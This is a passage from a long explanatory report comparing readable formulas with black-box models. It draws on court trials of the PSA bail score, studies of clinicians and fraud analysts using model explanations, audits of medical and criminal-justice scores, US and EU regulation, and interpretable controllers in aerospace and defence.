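|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed one court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Missed two or more in the past two years | 4 |
| Missed a court date more than two years ago | 1 |

Totals of 0, 1 and 2 become scores of 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Totals of 3 and 4 both become a 4, totals of 5 and 6 become a 5, and a total of 7 becomes a 6. Someone with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one missed date last year has 4 points and a score of 4. If the conviction turned out to be a clerical error, the total would fall to 3 but the score would still be 4.

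A second formula, which each jurisdiction sets for itself, turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge is free to ignore it.

Anyone could work out these scores on paper, but Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits officials from calculating them by hand, to avoid human error, so a computer does the arithmetic. It also requires every report to show the person's result on all nine factors, which lets a judge check the inputs against the record.

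### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, which the PSA does not use. The judge therefore had some information that could reveal a misleading score.

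The trial compares a formula with no formula. It can't show whether judges would have done better or worse with a network.

The first analysis covered 1,891 people and found little overall effect on decisions. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), it looked at only one judge. The share of people who got a signature bond was almost the same with and without the printout, but this hid two changes that cancelled out. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, list the judge's decisions by what the PSA recommended, and their counts give these percentages:

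| PSA recommendation | Signature bonds without the printout | Signature bonds with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| All cases | 75% | 74% |

Overall, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The increase of 5.6 percentage points is statistically significant but small.

In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in the full data, which ran to the end of 2019. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. Most of the drop in signature bonds was matched by a rise in bail of $500 or less.

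### Whether the decisions improved

Following a score more often improves decisions only if the score is right. This is hard to check because researchers can see how people given a signature bond behaved, but not how people given cash bail would have behaved with one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to get around this. They count two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind can be observed directly, but because of the random assignment, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If a smaller share of one group gets a signature bond and behaves well, a larger share must have been given cash bail unnecessarily.

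The counts in the 2020 paper are enough for a simple version of this calculation. For missed court dates:

| | Without the printout (943 people) | With the printout (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, attended | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |

With the printout, mistaken signature bonds rose by 0.2 points and unnecessary bail by 0.6, raising the judge's overall error rate by about 0.8 points. By the same calculation, the error rate fell by 1.7 points for new crimes and rose by 2.0 points for violent crimes. All three differences are well within their margins of error of roughly 5 to 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues' more refined estimates also show no significant change for any of the three. They looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended bail and cases where it didn't, and found no sign that the printout helped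 the judge overrule the PSA correctly. A modest benefit or harm is still possible.

They also estimated that always following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. So the judge was right to resist some of its recommendations, although we can't tell whether the visible inputs contributed to that.

Danser and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. In the group with the PSA, 28% were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group.

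They offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. A judge could not have discovered this by reading the points, because it depends on how local people behave. The other is that bail rarely changed behavior. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If a score changes the decision for 6% of people, and 5% of those respond to bail, the outcome changes for about three people in a thousand. A trial of this size could not detect that effect, however well the judges understood the formula.

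### Judges in Utah

The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from it. The Utah judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. They were much harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge had been more lenient. When the PSA recommended release without bail, Utah judges required bail about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen the recommendation and about 72% if they had.

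The judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 42% of cases without it and 48% with it. This increase of about six points was almost the same as in Dane County, although the starting rates were very different. In both places, a readable score moved judges slightly towards its recommendation, but most of their disagreement with it remained.

The 2026 paper also questions whether a risk score gives judges the right information. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of rearrest if released, and bail would lower the first one's risk to 10% but not change the second's. The PSA would give both the same score, so a judge who understood every point in the formula would still not know which defendant's risk bail would reduce.

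### Doctors and data scientists reading curves

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) directly tested how well doctors understood a model, which the court trials didn't do for judges and the PSA. Twelve clinicians reviewed eight plots from a GAM trained on a clinical task. Some plots showed how risk changed with one input, and others showed the joint effect of two inputs.

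The clinicians each judged 30 statements about the plots as true or false and got 83% right overall. Guessing would give 50%, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. They typically said they were certain they had understood. More complex plots were harder to read.

This is encouraging for readable models, but the clinicians only answered questions about what a plot showed. To catch an error like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, a doctor must also judge whether the curve makes medical sense.

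In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists explore a model with either GAM plots or SHAP. The researchers had put common faults in the data. They then surveyed 197 data scientists. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. These problems occurred with the GAM as well as SHAP, even though the GAM is interpretable by design.

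The two results are compatible. Hegselmann and colleagues asked doctors specific questions that directed them to the important features of each plot. Kaur and colleagues' data scientists had to decide for themselves what to look for, as a hospital's reviewers would. They also knew a lot about models but weren't experts on the people in the data, while the doctors knew the medicine. The studies used different plots and tasks, so we can't tell from them which kind of expertise matters more.

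### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

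| Help from the model | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy much more than the ordinary model raised it, and the heat maps didn't significantly reduce that loss.

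Advocates of equations could reply that this is evidence against heat maps. An equation with the same bias would contain a term that raises the predicted risk of pneumonia at age 80, and a doctor could read it. A heat map at best shows that the model is using the wrong part of the image, and the doctor has to work out why. This is reasonable, but no group in the study was given an equation. A term for old age might also look sensible to a doctor, since pneumonia is more common in older people.

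### Fraud analysts

Fraud analysts are useful participants because they make the same kind of decision hundreds of times and researchers can later find out which decisions were right. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with three analysts who reviewed real orders for an online shop. The shop uses a random forest to approve or reject the clearest cases and sends most of the uncertain ones to people. The analysts could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

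The researchers showed the analysts 500 orders under each of seven conditions. Two of these were placebos, in which the explanation highlighted randomly chosen inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions, counting the long-term value of customers. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300 and blocking a genuine one costs $80.

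| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and the model's score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score with random explanations | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score with irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 62 |

The score made the analysts faster and raised their accuracy from 77% to 82%, but it didn't significantly reduce the losses. They mostly improved by blocking fewer genuine orders, a mistake that costs less than approving a fraudulent one, and they still caught only about half of the fraud. None of the explanations improved their decisions. SHAP slowed them down by 16 seconds an order, yet the share of decisions they felt sure about rose by more than ten percentage points.

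The analysts could tell that the placebo explanations were poor, and rated the quality of their information much lower when given them. But they decided about as well as they did with the real explanations, so it seems they didn't use either kind much.

An earlier study with the same three analysts had concluded that explanations helped. In that study, every mistake counted equally and half of the orders were fraudulent, compared with a realistic 15% in the new one. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that these simplifications produced a misleading result, and the same could be true of other laboratory studies. But their own study tested only three analysts, and all of them saw the conditions in the same order, so they may have learned to ignore explanations before they reached the placebos.

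Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a larger study, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets about fraud, credit, income and pregnancy risks. Participants saw a model's score, either alone or with one of eight versions of SHAP, and decided whether the case was risky. No version significantly improved accuracy or consistently saved time, but three raised the odds of a more confident answer by about 50% to 60%.

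Five of the participants were professional fraud analysts. They worked a little faster than the others on a typical case but weren't significantly more accurate. The study could easily have missed a real advantage with so few analysts, and most of the datasets weren't about fraud. Everyone did much worse on cases where the model's score was far from the truth. Some of those cases were probably hard for anyone, but the result is also consistent with people relying on the model when it was wrong.

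This study came close to comparing an equation with a black box. Half of its models were logistic regressions, and the other half used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. But participants saw the same kind of SHAP chart for both, so nobody read the regression as an equation. The researchers included the type of model in their analysis but didn't report its effect in their results table. They published the data, so someone else could calculate it.

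### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave some professionals a readable formula and others an opaque network, then counted the errors each group caught. The court trials compared decisions made with a formula to decisions made without one. The studies of doctors and fraud analysts mostly compared a black box with and without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that a well-known study of five anaesthetists instead compared explained predictions with no predictions. Bell and colleagues did compare simple models with a random forest, but gave people no errors to find.

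A suitable trial would need at least four groups of cases, decided by the same kind of professional:

1. no model
2. a formula with its terms visible
3. the same formula with its terms hidden
4. a network about as accurate as the formula

Comparing the second group with the third would show what reading the formula adds, and comparing it with the fourth would show whether a hospital or court should prefer the formula. Without the third group, a difference between the formula and the network could come from their different mistakes rather than from anyone reading the formula. The network would also have to be as public as the formula.

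Researchers would then have to choose what to measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight. The first is that a person can take over when the system fails, the second is that the person detects the system's errors, and the third is that the two together do better than either alone. The third goal requires the person to accept correct outputs as well as overrule wrong ones. A doctor who rejects every alarming score would do well on the second measure and badly on the third. The trial would therefore need cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, including some errors that the researchers did not plant.

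Courts could run a trial comparing a visible formula with a network using methods they already have. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their approach extends to several AI systems, with each case randomly assigned to one of them. The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. With 1,891 cases in two groups, the Dane County analysis had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 percentage points in how often the judge agreed with the PSA. If the difference in agreement between the formula and the network were half that large, a trial would need about four times as many cases, or roughly 7,600, to have the same chance of detecting it in that one comparison.

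## Scrutiny by auditors, regulators and the public

Judges and doctors usually have only a few minutes for each case. Researchers, journalists and regulators don't decide cases, but they can spend months on one model and compare its outputs for thousands of people. They have criticised models of quite different kinds:

| Model | Form | Could outsiders read it? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
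| CKD-EPI kidney equation (2009) | Short equation | Yes | Higher estimates for Black patients |
| UK Transplant Benefit Score | Survival equations with 28 inputs | Yes | Younger patients lose out |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Logistic regression | No | Weak predictions |
| COMPAS | Hand-made score | No | Unequal error rates, and no more accurate than three short rules |

### A multiplier for race

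Glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, measures how fast the kidneys clean the blood. In adults under 60 it is normally above 90, according to OPTN (2022), the US organ transplant network. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. The CKD-EPI equation of 2009 also used race. For a man with creatinine above 0.9, it was:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

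A 60-year-old white man with a creatinine of 3.5 got a kidney function estimate of about 18. A Black man with the same age and test result got 18 × 1.159, or about 21. US patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their estimate is 20 or less, according to Renal Interventions' *Study finds creatinine-based eGFR equation could reduce racial differences*, so only the white man could start. A Black patient had to wait until the estimate without the multiplier fell to 20 / 1.159, or 17.3, which took an extra 16 months for someone losing two points a year.

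The race multiplier was deliberate, because earlier studies had suggested that Black people may naturally have higher creatinine, according to UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022). Critics could see the multiplier in the equation. They objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that the higher estimates made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed referrals to specialists.

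In 2021, the American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation recommended removing the adjustment, and researchers refitted the equation without race. The new version gives both men in the example an estimate of about 19. OPTN then proposed requiring race-neutral estimates. A later policy corrects waiting times that the old equations had shortened (HCPLive, 2026).

The new equation lowers the Black man's estimate and slightly raises the white man's. Nobody can tell from the formulas alone which estimates are more accurate, because that requires comparing them with GFR measured directly in patients. According to the American Society of Transplantation's *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, an equation that combines creatinine with cystatin C, a second blood marker, is more accurate than one that uses either marker alone.

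This case favours equations more than the other three do. Critics could point to a single number, work out whom it affected and ask for its removal. Even so, the number had been in print for 12 years, and an older equation used a larger number, 1.210.

A network with race among its inputs could have made the same adjustment, but critics would have had no single number to object to. An auditor could still detect the adjustment by running each patient's record twice, changing only the entry for race, and comparing the outputs. If the network instead inferred race from other inputs, the auditor would need to compare its estimates with measured GFR in each racial group.

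### A score that counts only five years

The UK has allocated many of its donor livers by formula since 20 March 2018, the start date in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It estimates how much longer the patient would live with the liver on offer:

score = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it

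Both predictions cover only the next five years. These invented patients show what follows:

| Years | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant, out of five | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Expected survival with a transplant, out of five | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Score | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 25 | 9 |

Under the formula, the older patient gets the liver because age raises the predicted risk of dying without a transplant, so older patients have more to gain within five years. The formula doesn't count any benefit after five years, which is when a young patient gains the most. A patient predicted to live for four of the next five years without a transplant can't score more than 1.0, however long the new liver would last.

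Whether this is a fault depends partly on what the scheme should achieve. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after a transplant got no worse. Death rates on the list also became more equal across ages, but allocation shifted from younger to older patients. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* notes that younger patients had always waited longer and the gap has since widened.

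Public criticism of the score took years to build. Five years after the scheme began, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) raised concerns in *The Lancet* in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. They argued that transparent algorithms let patients and doctors understand the basis of a decision. The score's formula, which has 28 inputs, was published, but evidently this did not provide enough of that understanding.

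The formula is hard to read. The effect of age comes from the difference between two predictions, so looking at age in only one of them is misleading. A patient's chance of an offer also depends on everyone else's score. A patient who scores 0.7 will get an offer if nobody on the list scores higher, but has almost no chance if fifty people do. To find out how long young patients would wait, someone had to apply the formula to a realistic list or examine the records afterwards.

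NHS Blood and Transplant has run tests of this kind on updated versions of the score. The original estimates for patients without cancer used a 51-year-old man who joined the list in 2006 as the baseline. The organisation's analysts calculated how assuming a later year would change the scores of people waiting at the time. The baseline year can affect how patients are ranked, though it is easy to overlook in a formula.

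### A proprietary equation for sepsis

Epic, an electronic health records company, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was a logistic regression built on data from three health systems. Epic kept it proprietary, which made it a black box despite its simple form.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had listed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

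Sepsis occurred in 70 of every 1,000 stays. A cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis gives the hospital 93 false alarms per 1,000 stays. If we convert AUC into cases as before, a model with an AUC of 0.63 catches about 15 of the 70 cases at that cut-off. Epic's figures would imply 27 to 37.

The gap has at least two possible causes. The researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. The model's inputs included medications, so some of its apparent success may have reflected treatment that doctors had already started. A reader of the formula might have suspected this at once. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers considered these codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.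 The choice of definition affects what the model learned to predict, but it wouldn't appear in the equation.

The Michigan team found the weakness without the formula, because the hospital had the model's scores and knew which patients developed sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A good result at one hospital would therefore have been weak evidence that the model would do well at another.

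### COMPAS and the limits of outcome audits

An **outcome audit** compares a model's outputs with what later happened to people, often separately for different groups. The best-known example examined COMPAS, which predicts rearrest using a secret formula, unlike the Public Safety Assessment, whose points are published. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores and arrest records from Broward County, Florida. Among people who weren't rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

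The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true, as two invented groups of 100 people show:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 60, of whom 36 are rearrested | 20, of whom 12 are rearrested |
| Not flagged | 40, of whom 8 are rearrested | 80, of whom 16 are rearrested |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not rearrested | 24 of 56 (43%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

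In both groups, 60% of flagged people and 20% of the others are rearrested, so a flag means the same thing. But people who aren't rearrested are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, because group A has a higher overall rearrest rate. Any imperfect score, including a short public one, faces some version of this conflict when rearrest rates differ. Publishing COMPAS wouldn't settle which kind of equality matters more.

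Publishing the COMPAS formula would let defendants check their own scores and let outsiders see what each factor contributes. Most of the factors may add little, since Rudin's three short rules predict about as well as COMPAS. Researchers discovered this similar performance without access to the formula.

Auditors can run an outcome audit on any model, including a network, if they can get its outputs and the outcomes. If the model is secret, they usually need a customer or public body that holds both to provide them. If the model is published, outsiders with suitable records can calculate the outputs themselves. This is easiest when the model has few inputs, but it is also possible for a network if its owner publishes the weights.

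The auditor also needs data on enough patients. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of death when the real risk is 15%. Among 100 of them, the auditor expects 10 deaths and sees about 15, which could be chance. Among 1,000, the difference is about 50 deaths, more than five times the typical random variation. This comparison may never reveal a fault that affects only patients with a rare combination of conditions.

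Past treatment can also mislead an audit that checks predictions against recorded outcomes. In the pneumonia project, a model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk would have passed such an audit, because those patients had received more intensive care and died less often. People found the pattern by reading a model. Reading a model also helps people repair it, since an audit can show that the model fails for some group without showing which part to change.

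### What the US rules ask for

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must support, not replace, a professional's judgement. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

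The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026, in the non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The guidance recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe, in plain language, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts for each patient and point out missing or unexpected values.

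The FDA's review condition does not require an equation. The agency wants the same information however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary, and it lists AI alongside statistical models and expert panels as possible methods. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The software fails the condition because doctors can't tell which inputs it used, how varied the training data were or which variables most influenced the recommendation. An equation could fail for the same reasons if it were hidden behind a calculator.

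A short formula makes the last of these easy to supply. A network's developer would probably need a post-hoc explanation, which might not match what the network did. The guidance also warns against information overload and suggests that some developers may need to test their displays on users. This advice is sensible, since people struggled with the longer apartment formula.

In some cases, the urgency of a decision matters more to regulators than the form of the model. The FDA reasons that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device even if its formula has three terms and appears on the screen. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*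 (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't clarified when a decision becomes "time-critical". As a partial guide, the FDA treats software that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours as a device, but doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a similar prediction about future risk in general.

Software that fails the review condition is subject to FDA oversight as a device, so a black-box network can still legally reach hospitals by that route.

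### What the EU rules ask for

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in education, credit, policing and medicine but not those used solely for military purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and known limitations and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

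Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop it. These requirements are close to the later steps in the argument for equations, which concern error detection and better decisions, but the Act lets developers choose how to meet them.

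Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank might satisfy this by giving the main reasons for refusing a loan, without disclosing a formula.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems:

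| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most general rules, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Transparency and oversight duties for listed uses, such as education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Lawmakers didn't postpone Article 86, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those don't apply until December 2027. People may find it hard to use before then.

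One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). So it isn't yet clear what evidence will show that a person can interpret a network's output well enough.

Like the FDA, the Act doesn't require a particular model form. Its new list of technologies for inspection bodies includes both rule-based AI and machine learning. A formula that people wrote entirely by hand may not count as AI under the Act, so a secret hand-made score like COMPAS could fall outside it. Neither the US nor the EU has adopted Rudin's proposal to bar a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

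Under both sets of rules, most of the information goes to the doctor or organisation using the model, so a developer could comply without publishing the formula. In the EU, though, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents about a system. The 2026 amendments also let more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without data on ethnicity, a hospital would struggle to test whether a model works equally well for Black and white patients.

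## Equation-form models in defence

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes, including the weapons for which some researchers now recommend equations. In a 2026 review, researchers at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute argued that military AI could be easier to oversee if it used equations or Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which have learned curves in place of weights. The review relies on other people's experiments, and the most relevant ones are in aerospace engineering.

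*Interpretable Machine Learning for Nonlinear Control via Kolmogorov–Arnold Decomposition* describes formulas that help keep a simulated aircraft stable. According to the paper, engineers can inspect how such a formula responds to each measurement, which could help with safety certification. The evidence so far consists of initial tests and a limited robustness check. Osman, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed sparse reinforcement learning for hybrid VTOL UAV control*, present equations for a drone that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. They tested the equations in simulation and on a tethered prototype, but not in free flight.

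An equation can be useful for reasons other than interpretability. In *Towards Sparse Hardware-Efficient Control of the DelFly*, Bakker and Mohammad (2025) wanted one for a flapping-wing drone weighing about 30 grams because a large network would need too much computing power. They tested their method on a simulated pendulum.

All of these results are about how well an equation controls a machine. They don't show whether a person could use the equation to oversee the machine.

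### Why control suits equations

A flight controller takes a few physical quantities that engineers already understand, such as the aircraft's tilt and how fast it is turning, and uses them to control the motors or control surfaces. *Automatic design of interpretable control laws through parametrized Genetic Programming* (Marchetti, Pietropolli and colleagues, 2024) explains that an engineer who knows a controller's formula can combine it with the equations of motion and analyse whether the whole system is stable. The program in that paper found formulas close to the known best ones for an oscillator and for a pendulum on a cart. *Explainable Machine Learning Control* (2020) adds that engineers can adjust a constant in a formula when conditions change and know what the adjustment will do.

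### One controller in full

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examined a formula that another team had published for a standard test problem. A weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The formula is:

torque = −7.08 × sin θ − (13.39 × sin θ + 3.12 × ω) / cos θ + 0.27

Torque is the motor's turning force, which the simulator limits to between −2 and 2. θ is the angle from upright, and ω is the speed of rotation.

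A reader can work out from the formula how the motor behaves. When the pendulum hangs straight down, sin θ is 0 and cos θ is −1, so the torque is 3.12 × ω + 0.27. The motor pushes in the direction the pendulum is already moving, like someone pushing a child on a swing. When the pendulum is upright, cos θ is 1 and the torque is −3.12 × ω + 0.27, so the motor acts as a brake.

The 0.27 means that the motor keeps pushing even when the pendulum is upright and still. To find out what that does, we need the equation of motion. With the test problem's usual settings, the pendulum's acceleration is 15 × sin θ from gravity plus 3 × torque from the motor. For small angles, sin θ is about θ and cos θ is about 1, which gives:

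acceleration ≈ −46.4 × θ − 9.4 × ω + 0.81

The first term pulls the pendulum back like a spring, and the second slows it like friction, so small disturbances die out. The pendulum comes to rest where 46.4 × θ equals 0.81, about one degree from upright. An engineer could estimate the same numbers for a network by computer, but couldn't derive them in a few lines of algebra.

The formula also performed about as well as a deep network in the simulator used for training, averaging −150 to the network's −149. The score subtracts penalties for tilt, speed and effort, so 0 would be perfect. Cyranka and colleagues then switched to another way of calculating motion that approximates the same physics. The training simulator updates the pendulum's speed first and uses the new speed to update its position, while the alternative uses the old speed.

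| Simulator | Time step | Formula | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training version | 0.05 | −150 | −149 |
| Alternative version | 0.05 | −703 | −138 |
| Training version | 0.025 | −318 | −298 |
| Alternative version | 0.025 | −994 | −278 |

(Halving the time step roughly doubles the penalties even for a good controller, so the fair comparison is across each row.)

The formula did much worse in the alternative simulator because, from some starting positions, the pendulum fell into a repeating motion and never settled. Cyranka and colleagues used interval arithmetic to prove that these motions exist. The stability calculation above doesn't rule them out, since it covers only small tilts. So someone could read the formula, understand its strategy, correctly show that it is stable near upright, and still miss its worst fault.

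Dividing by cos θ makes the formula's output enormous when the pendulum is nearly horizontal, but this probably isn't the only cause of the problem, because formulas that the researchers built without division had it too. One of these formulas scored −165 in the training simulator and −659 in the alternative. A network with only ten nodes scored −157 and −304, which puts it between the formulas and the deep network. The researchers suspect that simpler controllers are generally less robust.

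Two small test problems are limited evidence for that conclusion. In the other problem, a pendulum on a cart, the deep network was again better on average, but its worst runs weren't always better than the formula's. In one modified simulator, the worst run the researchers found for the network scored −396,075, compared with −11,204 for the formula. The formula's failures were also easier to prove. The researchers couldn't calculate rigorous penalties for the network's bad runs because the calculated ranges became too wide as they passed through its layers.

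### Networks with a stability proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network is stable too. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) pairs a network controller with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy. If this quantity always falls until the aircraft reaches the desired state, the aircraft must settle there. In 10,000 simulations of a simplified four-rotor drone, the network stabilised the drone from more starting positions than a standard linear formula did, partly because only the network accounted for the motors' limits.

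This weakens the argument in *Explainable Machine Learning Control* that networks can't be analysed mathematically because they are black boxes. But the comparison was with a linear formula, and a learned nonlinear one might have done better.

Another option is to explain the network after training. Yue, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for three-axis robust attitude control*, trained networks to steer a simulated flying-wing aircraft, a tailless design that is hard to stabilise. The networks could control it in severe turbulence. The researchers used SHAP to see how much each input contributed to the controls over time, and interpreted the results using flight dynamics. This analysis could help an engineer notice a strange response, but it can't show that the aircraft will always recover.

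### Recognising targets

A camera or radar image gives a model thousands of raw numbers that mean little individually, and a Kolmogorov-Arnold network doesn't solve this problem. *KAN-powered large-target detection for automotive radar* (2025) describes a basic layout in which a network with M inputs first calculates 2M + 1 sums, using a separate curve for every connection, and then passes each sum through one more curve. The total is (2M + 1) × (M + 1) curves. The pendulum controller, with three inputs, would need 28 curves, which a patient engineer could plot and study. A radar image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs and would need about 34 million.

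Developers can avoid this by letting an ordinary network process the image first. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Satellite Image Classification in Remote Sensing* (2024) attaches a Kolmogorov-Arnold network to existing image networks, so its curves apply to features those networks have extracted. The curves may be readable, but the features usually have no names. Both studies are civilian, so they are weak evidence about finding military targets, which an enemy may have camouflaged.

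*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equation more meaningful inputs. In its experiments on video games, a network finds the objects on the screen and a formula chooses the move from their positions. The formula scored 3,250 on the game it learned from and 1,950 on an earlier game in the same series with slightly different graphics, where the object detector's precision fell from 85% to 52%. The formula had not changed, so an operator who checked it would have found nothing wrong. Even so, it lost much less of its score on the unfamiliar game than the black-box network it was based on, which fell from 3,000 to 150 at most.

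Some radar tasks are closer to control, because a radar can measure an object's distance and speed directly. A formula that separates missiles from airliners by speed, height and rate of climb could work without a network. An operator could check each of those inputs on the screen, but couldn't do the same for a formula that identifies a tank from a network's features.

### What military rules ask for

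The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One is that AI should be traceable, meaning that the relevant staff understand the technology and how developers built it, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

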